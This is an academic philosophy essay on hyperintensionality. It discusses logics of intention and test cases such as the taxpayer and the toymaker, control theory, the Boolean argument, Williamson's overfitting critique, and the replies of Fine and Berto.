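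This result makes the dental case hard for the theory to handle. To lose one's teeth is not to keep them, so the two propositions are that there is a 50% chance that he keeps his teeth and that there is a 50% chance that he does not. The formal language cannot express chances. If we added an operator for "There is a 50% chance that" and, as with "not", let it make no difference to s, both sentences would contain only the atomic sentence "He keeps his teeth", and the theory couldn't distinguish them. It can distinguish them only if we treat the two sentences about chances as atomic and ignore what they have in common.

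Since only atomic sentences matter, we can replace the points with sets of atomic sentences. Khaitovich and Özgün do this in their completeness proof, where each decision problem is a set of atomic sentences and fusion is union. A sentence partly solves a problem if all its atomic sentences are in that set. The stricter version of awareness logic works the same way, except that its sets contain what the agent is aware of rather than what the agent is deciding.

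### Do the propositions agree at every possible world?

Khaitovich and Özgün read □ as "It is a priori that" in some examples and "The agent knows that" in others. In the tax case, they say the propositions are equivalent in all worlds that comply with the monarchy's customs. But the monarch could have broken with custom and spent the money on a road, so the propositions are not necessarily equivalent in the unrestricted sense.

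A decision problem can include worlds where the citizen pays and the monarch builds a road. The cell for paying then contains both these worlds and worlds where she holds ceremonies, so "The monarch spends her taxes on ceremonies" is undefined, and the citizen doesn't intend it. The partition theory already needs such worlds for Carol, so including them here isn't a special exception for the taxpayer.

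The same reply works for the clerk if the station could have moved train (2;13) to platform 1. The cell for selling this ticket would then contain some worlds where the train leaves from platform 1 and others where it leaves from platform 2, so the clerk wouldn't count as intending the customer to leave from platform 2. If the number is by definition a record of platform and hour, there are no worlds where train (2;13) leaves from platform 1. But then it is less clear that the clerk can intend the customer to get (2;13) without intending anything about the platform.

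In the dental case the equivalence is a matter of arithmetic, so adding worlds makes no difference. The judgement about intention is doubtful here, because it seems natural to say that the patient intends to bring his risk of losing his teeth down to 50%. The explanation based on control also seems to rely on an ambiguity. The patient can't prevent the risk from being at least 50%, but he controls whether it is exactly 50%, because it will be 100% if he refuses treatment. Only the proposition with "exactly" is equivalent to his having an exactly 50% chance of keeping his teeth. Peet's view that we always intend one thing rather than another fits this case well, since the patient intends a 50% risk rather than a 100% risk, but not rather than no risk.

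The case against partitions is strongest with examples that combine a necessary equivalence with a clear judgement about intention. Suppose a toymaker wants to glue felt strips of equal length along the edges of a wooden triangle, and so intends its three sides to be equal. She knows the theorem that the pupil in the earlier example had not met, and foresees that the angles will be equal too, but she has no interest in them. Finding unequal angles would bother her only because it would mean that the sides were unequal. Plausibly, she doesn't intend the angles to be equal. "The sides are equal" and "the angles are equal" are true at the same possible worlds, so if we treat both sentences as atomic, partitions can't separate them, whichever worlds we choose.

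### Where does the solution function come from?

Problem-sensitive models give the right result for the toymaker if equal angles don't partly solve her problem. But the definition of a solution function also allows us to say that they do. If we choose one function over another only because we already know what she intends, the function records the difference between the two propositions without explaining it.

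Khaitovich and Özgün say that a proposition A partly solves a problem if and only if the problem includes deciding whether A. We can therefore get some guidance from what the agent is deliberating about. Beddor and Goldstein also appeal to deliberation to answer the worry that their solution is "stipulative rather than explanatory".

This works well for the clerk, who is thinking about numbers. It helps less with a taxpayer who thinks about the ceremonies, hesitates because she finds them wasteful, and pays anyway. Like Beddor and Goldstein's reflective carouser, she considers the side effect and still doesn't intend it.

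Beddor and Goldstein's procedure for the carouser lists only what she believes will help to satisfy her desires, then turns that list into a partition. Khaitovich and Özgün could apply the first step to the taxpayer and skip the second, since a list of atomic sentences can itself serve as a decision problem. Paying would stay on the taxpayer's list and ceremonies would drop out. Turning the list into a partition might bring the ceremonies back in.

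The procedure has more trouble with a clerk who also thinks about the platform. Handing over a ticket for (2;13) and handing over a ticket for a train from platform 2 seem to be the same act. If so, it is hard to see how only one of them could help cause what the clerk wants. We might replace causation with explanation, which can distinguish between equivalent facts, and say that the customer is satisfied because the ticket has the right number and not because it has the right platform.

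### Control and explanation

Khaitovich and Özgün mention an account of this kind in a footnote. On older views, people control whatever they can bring about by their actions, and someone who can bring about one of two equivalent propositions can bring about the other. On more recent views, people control something only if their actions are central to the explanation of why it happens. Equivalent propositions can have different explanations. For example, the proposition that grass is green is true because grass is green, and not the other way round. Khaitovich and Özgün don't develop the idea, but they refer to Mikayla Kelley's theory of control.

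Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, treats control as relative to a description. Someone may control a movement of their arm as a raising of the arm, but not as the knocking over of a cup. To control something under a description, a person has to meet three conditions:

- The person aims at it under that description.
- Their success is not an accident. For example, they would still have succeeded if the circumstances had been slightly different.
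- Their aim helps to explain this success, and the rest of the explanation lies either in their own body and mind or in something they use as a means.

The last condition supports the judgement about the taxpayer. The money goes on ceremonies largely because of the monarch, and the taxpayer isn't using the monarch as a means to anything.

But the theory doesn't support a general explanation of why people don't intend side effects. Kelley counts a foreseen side effect as something a person aims at, in a weak sense, because the person expects their action to bring it about. The pilot who bombs the munitions factory can therefore control the killing of the civilians under that description. By the same reasoning, a clerk who knows where the train leaves from controls the sale of a ticket for platform 2.

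One could require a stronger kind of aim, such as an intention. The clerk would then lack control over the platform only because the clerk doesn't intend anything about it, so we couldn't use the lack of control to explain the missing intention. To avoid this circle, an explanatory account of control would have to leave out the aim and rely on the explanation alone. Its defenders would then need to show why the clerk's action explains the number on the customer's ticket any better than it explains the platform.

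### Selected wishes and hyperintensional truthmakers

Other logics of intention restrict closure with lists of sentences. In *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents Using the KARO Framework*, Van Linder, Meyer and van der Hoek model an agent's wishes with a clause like Hintikka's, and the agent then selects some of those wishes. A goal is a selected wish that isn't yet true and that the agent can bring about. The set of selected sentences acts "as a kind of awareness", so the taxpayer can have paying as a goal without having ceremonies as one. Goals can't already be true, so nobody has a tautology as a goal and the problem with Int ⊤ doesn't arise.

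Khaitovich and Özgün object to an earlier logic by the same three computer scientists. They argue that awareness can't explain why people don't intend what they foresee. The taxpayer, for example, is fully aware of the ceremonies without intending them. This is a good objection if the list represents awareness in the ordinary sense, but a list of choices is closer to what a theory of intention needs. But an unrestricted list can contain "A and B" without containing A, so the logic doesn't guarantee that people who choose a conjunction also choose its parts. Khaitovich and Özgün's fourth axiom guarantees this for intentions.

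Bowen (2017), in *Epistemic Modality and Hyperintensionality in Mathematics*, covers three kinds of intention: acting intentionally, acting with an intention that explains the action, and intending to do something later. (Another version of the book gives the author's name as David Elohim.) Bowen first states conditions in terms of possible worlds. For instance, someone intends to do something in the future only if they do it at a later time in some possible world. Bowen then makes intention hyperintensional by replacing worlds with truthmakers that also have topics. This could separate the taxpayer's two propositions, because only one of them is about ceremonies.

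However, Bowen gives only necessary conditions for each kind of intention, which can rule out an intention but can't establish that the taxpayer intends to pay. Bowen also argues that all three kinds of intention are directed at expected utility, which depends on how likely an agent thinks an outcome is, given an action, and how much the agent values it. But if probabilities and values attach to sets of possible worlds, as they do in many versions of decision theory, necessarily equivalent propositions have the same expected utility. The toymaker's equal sides and equal angles would then have the same expected utility, although she intends only the equal sides.

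## Are the finer distinctions real, and how fine should they be?

The toymaker seems to intend her triangle's sides to be equal without intending its angles to be equal, although she knows she can't have one without the other. Intensionalists often answer such examples one at a time, as when Stalnaker says that people don't know what a sentence expresses. They also have two general arguments that would apply to every example, one about the meaning of "not" and the other about how far we should trust our judgements about examples.

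### The Boolean argument

It is natural to explain "not" by saying that "not A" is true when A is false, and not otherwise. If that is all there is to its meaning, there may be no room for two propositions that are necessarily equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this argument to Cresswell, who presented it in 2002 against structured propositions, and to Stalnaker, who suggested it in 1996 against impossible worlds. It goes roughly like this:

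1. For every proposition A, exactly one proposition is true at just the worlds where A is false. This is the negation of A.
2. Suppose that C and D are different propositions that are true at the same worlds.
3. C and D are also false at the same worlds. So, by step 1, they have the same negation. Call it N.
4. N is false at just the worlds where C is true, which are also the worlds where D is true.
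5. So C and D are both true at just the worlds where N is false.
6. By step 1, only one proposition is true at just those worlds. So C and D are the same proposition, which contradicts step 2.

A similar argument works for "and". Suppose that, for any A and B, only one proposition is true exactly when A and B are both true. Let A and B both be C. Then C and D are each true exactly when C and C are both true, so C and D must be the same proposition.

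Opponents reject step 1. Let C be the proposition that the triangle's sides are all equal, and D that its angles are all equal. "The sides are not all equal" and "The angles are not all equal" are both true at just the worlds where C is false. Anyone who thinks C and D are different will think the two negative propositions are different too, and that only the first is the negation of C.

Step 1 is also very close to the conclusion. Every proposition is true at exactly the worlds where its negation is false, so if only one proposition can be true at exactly those worlds, no two propositions are necessarily equivalent. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who isn't already an intensionalist, but opponents still need to say what "not" contributes besides a truth condition. In two-component semantics, negation reverses the truth value at each world and keeps the topic. In Fine's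 semantics, it swaps truthmakers and falsemakers, and in a structured proposition, it adds a part. On all three accounts, "not A" is true exactly when A is false, but that truth condition doesn't determine which proposition "not A" expresses.

### Explanations and synonyms

In his 2024 book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Timothy Williamson argues that hyperintensional theories overfit their data. Suppose a scientist has twenty measurements, one of which is wrong because somebody misread a dial. A complicated enough equation will fit all twenty, including the wrong one, but it will predict new measurements badly. The data for hyperintensional theories are judgements about examples, and Williamson thinks that many of these judgements come from heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes mislead us.

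His main evidence comes from pairs of sentences like these:

| Sounds true | Sounds false |
|---|---|
| The proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white. | Snow is white because the proposition that snow is white is true. |
| Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox. | Vera is a female fox because Vera is a vixen. |
| Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse. | Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze. |

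Philosophers use the first pair to argue that "because" is hyperintensional, since "Snow is white" and "The proposition that snow is white is true" are necessarily equivalent. But the sentences in each of the other pairs differ only in which synonym they use. "Furze" and "gorse", for example, are two words for the same shrub. If the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its words and how they are put together, swapping synonyms can't change its truth value. So at least one of our judgements about each of these pairs is wrong.

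Williamson's explanation is that we judge "A because B" by asking whether B would be a good answer to the question "Why A?" Someone who wonders why furze is as prickly as gorse is helped by hearing that furze is gorse, but not by hearing that furze is furze. We then mistake the unhelpful answer for a false one. If we judge the first pair in the same way, our judgements about it are poor evidence about snow or truth.

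This doesn't show that our judgements about the first pair are mistaken, only that we have less reason to trust them. Williamson, in *Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions*, tries to bring the comparison closer. Fine argued in 1994 that being Socrates is essential to Socrates, while belonging to the set that contains only him is not, although necessarily both are true of him or neither is. Williamson compares two claims about numbers:

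- It is essential to 8 that it is 8.
- It is essential to 8 that it is 9 − 1.

If we think of numbers as built up from 0 by adding 1, the second claim seems false, because 9 comes after 8 and is no part of what 8 is. But 9 − 1 is the number 8, so both claims attribute the same thing to the same number. Williamson suggests that we tend to reject a claim about essence if it mentions anything that looks irrelevant, and that we reject the claim about Socrates and his set for the same reason.

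The argument assumes that "9 − 1" contributes only a number to the proposition the sentence expresses, but not that propositions are sets of worlds. Williamson replies to anyone who doubts that "9 − 1" works this way that we can decide to use it so, as mathematicians do, and the second claim will still sound false. He admits that the comparison has limits, since it would be "obviously foolish" to deny arithmetic but not to deny that "p" and "p, or p and q" express the same proposition.

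### What Williamson says about belief

We ascribe beliefs to people largely based on what they say or would say. Williamson (2026), in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, treats this as another heuristic, and uses an example of Kripke's to show that it can lead to contradictions. Peter has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman, but doesn't realise they are the same man. He agrees that Paderewski was musical when thinking of the pianist, but not when thinking of the statesman. If people believe exactly what they would agree to, Peter both does and doesn't believe that Paderewski was musical. By normal standards there is only one name here, so giving different contents to different names won't solve the puzzle.

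Williamson concludes that such puzzles are better evidence of how we read other people's minds than of what "believes" means. Philosophers consider imaginary people using the same ability and fallible heuristics they use for real people. He therefore keeps the simple view that belief is a relation between a person and a set of worlds, and accepts that some of our ordinary belief reports are seriously mistaken. On this view, "The child believes that 2 + 2 = 4" and "The child believes Fermat's Last Theorem" have the same truth value.

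In return, he can use the same kind of content for all evidence. Suppose you look at a tree and say "This tree is dead". Your evidence is visual and your claim is verbal, so it would be hard to compare them if their contents had different kinds of structure. If both contents are sets of worlds, we can ask whether the first entails the second or makes it probable, using the same mathematics as probability theory.

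Williamson still has to explain why the child can answer one question and not the other. He appeals to guises, the different ways in which people represent the same proposition. For example, someone can understand both "furze" and "gorse" and still doubt that they name the same plant. Such a person might know that if a certain bush is gorse, it is prickly. They can then conclude that it is prickly on hearing "That is gorse", but not on hearing "That is furze". The two remarks have the same content, so the difference must lie in how the person represents it. Williamson compares guises to the corrections that scientists make when they know that a model goes wrong under certain conditions. Guises help us predict what people will infer or do, but they are not part of the meaning of "believes".

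Williamson rejects the principle that a person believes a proposition if they believe it under at least one guise. Many people are over 90% confident that George Orwell wrote *1984* and under 10% confident that Eric Blair did. Since Orwell was Blair, applying the principle to degrees of confidence would imply that these people have both high and low confidence in one proposition. Williamson says instead that reports of attitudes are vague, like the word "bald", and gives no general rule for when belief under a guise counts as belief. So the two reports about the child must have the same truth value, but we can't tell from his theory which one.

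Harvey Lederman, who commented on the book at the same symposium, suspects Williamson of making semantics simple by making psychology complicated. Williamson replies that everyone needs an account of how we read minds, and that his heuristics are the simplest plausible ones. This seems a fair defense of the heuristics, but not of guises. A full account of a mathematician's guises would have to explain how she gets from the axioms to a theorem and why this takes her years. Theories of impossible worlds and counted steps try to explain the same things. Berto similarly suspects that a detailed account of guises would turn out to be a theory of meaning.

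Lederman prefers a theory he developed with Jeremy Goodman, in which the conversation determines which ways of representing a proposition count for a belief report. Williamson thinks this makes it too hard to pass on what we know. Suppose Linda tells Mona, "John believes that I am rich." Mona later wants to tell Nora, but she doesn't know whether John knows Linda by name or only by sight. On the Goodman–Lederman theory, "John believes that Linda is rich" could be false in the second conversation even though Linda's remark was true in the first.

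### Berto's reply

Berto points out that hyperintensionalists need only one pair of necessarily equivalent sentences that say different things, whereas Williamson has to explain away every such pair. His own examples contain neither "because" nor "believes":

- 2 + 2 = 4.
- 3 + 3 = 6.
- Equilateral triangles are equiangular.

These sentences seem to say three different things because they are about different things. The first two have the same structure and equally familiar words, and neither is offered as an explanation, so it is hard to see how Williamson's heuristics could account for the difference. Berto accuses intensionalists of underfitting, which means keeping a simple model by ignoring good data. He adds that people usually give up errors about probability once they understand them, but it is hard to imagine an explanation that would convince competent speakers that the first and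 third sentences say the same thing. This last point is not conclusive, since many optical illusions persist when we know how they work.

In *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism* (Fine and Williamson 2026), held in Oxford in March, Williamson gave an answer that would also cover Berto's examples. "Mary is either guilty or not guilty" is about Mary, and the same sentence with "John" is about John. But Williamson holds that being about someone is a feature of what we say, not of the proposition we express, and that to think otherwise is to project our language onto the world. Fine replied that either Mary's being guilty or her not being guilty could make the first sentence true, and that both facts are plainly about Mary.

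Williamson's answer makes it harder for him to describe people who lack a concept. In an earlier book he wrote that a perfect logician who knows p might not know "p or q", because they might lack the concepts needed to grasp q. But if propositions are sets of worlds, p is the same proposition as "p and (q or not q)", so anyone who grasps p grasps both, even without the concepts in q. Williamson would then have to say that William III grasped the proposition that England could avoid war with France and either could or could not avoid nuclear war, and lacked only a guise involving nuclear war.

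The charge of overfitting does expose a weakness in theories that use topics. Two-component semantics has no rule for when atomic sentences share a topic, so we can choose whichever topics give the result we want. Khaitovich and Özgün's solution function similarly lets us choose which sentences partly solve a problem. In both cases our freedom is limited, because once we have chosen for atomic sentences, the rules determine the rest.

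### Fine's replies

In the Oxford debate, Fine argued that the synonym pairs don't discredit the other examples. He suggested restating each claim so that our choice of words can't matter. If X is the plant furze and Y is the plant gorse, the contrast between "X is as prickly as Y because X is Y" and "X is as prickly as Y because X is X" disappears, since X and Y are the same plant. But if P is the proposition that it is raining, it still seems right that P is true because it is raining. So only our judgement about furze depends on the words.

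Fine also argued that a language can be hyperintensional even if the world is not. Suppose that facts are identical whenever they necessarily occur together. Different sentences can still be connected to the facts in different ways. "Johnny is having ice cream" corresponds to one possible fact, while "Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate" corresponds to two, although the sentences are equivalent. Fine uses the difference to explain what is wrong with this argument of Johnny's:

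1. I may have ice cream.
2. Having ice cream is equivalent to having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate.
3. So I may have ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate.
4. If I may do one thing or another, I may do either.
5. So I may have ice cream and chocolate.

Fine blocks the step to 3 by denying that equivalent sentences are interchangeable after "I may". An intensionalist could instead reject 4 and say that "or" doesn't guarantee permission for both options, even though people who offer a choice usually mean to permit both. So the example doesn't refute intensionalism, but Fine's explanation of it doesn't depend on how clear or familiar the words are.

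Williamson objects that truthmakers work well for a few simple kinds of sentence and poorly for others. For instance, it is unclear what makes it true that there are no dragons. Fine mentions one possible answer, a very large fact that combines each thing's not being a dragon with there being no other things. Williamson replies that "there are no other things" is the same kind of statement we were trying to explain.

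Fine and Williamson also disagree about falsemakers. Fine's semantics assigns them to atomic sentences separately from truthmakers. Williamson objects that a language student who was told exactly what would make a sentence true could not reasonably complain of having learned only half its meaning. In *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'*, Fine (2026) accepts that this is a real problem and proposes to derive the falsemakers from the truthmakers using a relation of exclusion. For example, a patch's being red excludes its being green, but its being red and round does not exactly exclude its being green, because the shape is irrelevant.

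Williamson sees exclusion as one more thing theorists can adjust to fit the data. Fine replies that it is a constant, like the speed of light, and that intensionalists rely on a similar constant when they assume a particular set of possible worlds. Williamson points out that we can still choose a hypothesis that suits our theory when we don't know a constant's value.

Both philosophers value simplicity, but Williamson is more suspicious of apparent counterexamples to a simple theory that works well, and Fine is more willing to build a theory from particular examples. Williamson also argues that possible worlds transformed philosophy within a decade and soon had uses in linguistics, computer science and economics, whereas hyperintensionalists have not agreed on a framework after more than thirty years. Fine accepts that hyperintensionalists may still be "awaiting our Kripke", but says that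 their work is at an early stage.

### Does the charge apply to intention?

Williamson says that puzzles like that of Hesperus and Phosphorus arise for most attitudes, but he doesn't discuss intention. His remarks about belief don't easily carry over to intention, because his puzzles involve people who fail to connect two ways of representing something, whereas the toymaker knows that the sides are equal if and only if the angles are.

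Williamson's heuristic about "Why?" is a greater threat. We often explain what people are doing by saying what they intend. If someone asks why the toymaker is sanding down one edge, "so that the sides will be equal" is a good answer and "so that the angles will be equal" is not. Williamson could say that we mistake this difference in how helpful the answers are for a difference in what she intends.

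We can test this suggestion with his own synonyms. Suppose a gardener knows that furze is gorse and intends to plant furze. It would be odd to say that she doesn't intend to plant gorse. The apparent difference in intention disappears when everyone knows that the two words mean the same. But the difference between intending equal sides and intending equal angles remains even though the toymaker knows the theorem. Fine's method gives the same result, because sides and angles are different things whatever we call them. So our judgement about the toymaker is probably not just a reaction to the wording.

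The charge is stronger against the cases of the dental patient and the clerk. A 50% chance of keeping one's teeth and a 50% chance of losing them are the same prospect, described favourably in one case and unfavourably in the other, and Knobe found that people's judgements about what someone does intentionally depend on whether the result is good or bad. And if a train's number by definition records its platform and hour, the clerk resembles the gardener more than the toymaker. The taxpayer poses no problem for intensionalists, because the monarch could have spent the money on something else.

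An intensionalist could also accept our judgement about the toymaker and explain it by saying that she intends a single proposition under the guise of a sentence about sides. But Williamson wants to use guises only when he has to, as corrections to a simpler model. Here he would need them to describe a well-informed person who has made no mistake.

### How fine should propositions be?

If each sentence expressed its own proposition, "It's windy and rainy" could not mean the same as "It's rainy and windy", and no translation could be exact. Williamson points out that if propositions mirrored grammar closely, even small differences between languages would affect what people could say in them. Polish, like most Slavic languages, has no articles, for example, so perhaps no Polish sentence could mean exactly what "The dog is asleep" means.

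Defenders of structured propositions want to stop short of this, but it is hard to say where. Williamson starts from the principle that if two propositions are the same, they result from applying the same operation to the same input. Let DOUBLE be the single operation of negating something twice. Applying DOUBLE to P gives the same proposition as applying NOT to NOT-P. By the principle, DOUBLE is then the same operation as NOT, and P is the same proposition as NOT-P, which is absurd. (This is a different problem from the Russell–Myhill contradiction.)

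Fine responds by restricting the principle to basic operations, the ones we actually use to build a proposition. DOUBLE isn't basic, because it consists of two uses of NOT. Williamson then asks which operations are basic. We can define "and" using "not" and "or", and "or" using "not" and "and", so it would be arbitrary to count only one of them as basic. If both are basic, "A and B" expresses a different proposition from "It is not the case that not A or not B". Fine tentatively counts "and", "or" and "not" as basic but not "neither… nor". Williamson thinks that by this point propositions have become "glorified sentences".

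There are also reasons to want very fine distinctions. If someone can believe a conjunction but fail to draw the obvious conclusion that its first part is true, a realistic theory of their reasoning may need to distinguish contents that amount to the same claim. So how fine the distinctions should be seems to depend on what we want a theory to do.

It would be convenient if we could at least rank hyperintensional operators by fineness. One operator is finer than another if every exchange of sentences that preserves truth after the first also preserves truth after the second, but not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Levin Hornischer to show that some operators can't be ranked. Lois Lane doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman, and Clark is in New York because he loves the Guggenheim Museum. Consider four sentences:

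- A: Clark loves the Guggenheim.
- B: The sentence "Clark loves the Guggenheim" is true.
- C: Clark is in New York.
- D: Superman is in New York.

| Operator | Can we exchange A and B? | Can we exchange C and D? |
|---|---|---|
| Lois Lane knows that … | yes | no |
| … because Clark loves the Guggenheim | no | yes |

Lois knows how truth works, so she knows that Clark loves the museum if and only if she knows that it is true that Clark loves the museum. But she knows that Clark is in New York without knowing that Superman is. "Because" distinguishes the first pair of propositions but not the second. It is true that Clark loves the museum because he loves it, but he doesn't love it because he loves it. Clark is in New York because he loves the museum, and this also explains why Superman is there, since they are the same man.

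Strictly speaking, A and B are not necessarily equivalent, since the sentence in quotation marks might have meant something else. We can avoid this by making B about the proposition that Clark loves the museum. Williamson would still question the example, because it relies on the kinds of judgement about "knows" and "because" that he distrusts.

Knowledge and intention can't be ranked by how fine-grained they are either, at least for a single person. The toymaker knows that the sides will be equal and that the angles will be equal, but she intends only that the sides be equal. If she has never heard of Fermat's Last Theorem, she knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but not the theorem, and she intends neither.

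This makes some philosophers, including Hannes Leitgeb, sceptical that a single theory could cover all hyperintensional operators. But operators that we can't rank may still apply to the same propositions, provided the propositions are fine-grained enough for all of them. Propositions that work for both "knows" and "because" have to separate A from B and C from D, even if some of these distinctions make no difference to one of the operators. The more operators we include, the closer propositions come to being as fine-grained as sentences.

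We could instead use fairly coarse propositions, such as sets of worlds paired with topics, and add a different condition for each attitude. The logics of ignorance already add a condition about what a person grasps, and the logic of intention adds one about what a person is deciding. This approach would treat both attitudes in similar ways, although Lois's ignorance about Superman would still need a separate explanation.

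### Representations and the world

"Knows" and "because" may also be hyperintensional for different reasons. Lois's ignorance depends on how she thinks of Clark, while the explanation of why he is in New York doesn't seem to depend on how anyone thinks of him. *Sources of hyperintensionality* (Lenta 2023) defends this distinction between representational and worldly hyperintensionality, which Daniel Nolan introduced in 2014. Nolan classifies phenomena by the language we need to describe them, so running might count as extensional, necessity as intensional and belief as hyperintensional. He thinks that if we also need hyperintensional language to describe things that have nothing to do with minds or words, this is evidence that not all hyperintensionality is representational.

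Darragh Byrne and Naomi Thompson accept that we need language that draws these finer distinctions, but argue that the distinctions always come from our representations. On a view like Frege's, "Socrates exists" and "The set whose only member is Socrates exists" express different ways of thinking, which is why we can't swap them in "The set exists because Socrates does."

Lenta objects that somebody may know who Socrates was, understand set theory perfectly and still insist that the set containing only Socrates depends on him and not the other way round. It is hard to say what cognitive limitation could explain this. Lenta also compares the distinction with necessity, since the number ten is necessarily even regardless of how we represent it. Williamson could reply to the first point that even experts may rely on a heuristic that makes them reject whatever looks irrelevant. The second point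 shows that a distinction we draw in language can also belong to the world, but it doesn't show that this one does.

The case for hyperintensional ignorance doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. Even if the two sentences describe the same fact about the world, it is still a fact about William III that he could think about war but not about nuclear war.

Intention is more complicated. The toymaker's attitude is also a fact about her mind, but it doesn't come from any limitation, so representational hyperintensionality isn't always a sign of ignorance or poor reasoning. And if Khaitovich and Özgün are right that we can intend only what we control, and control depends on what explains what, a theory of intention may need hyperintensional explanations as well. Then Williamson's doubts about "because" would also apply to this account of intention.
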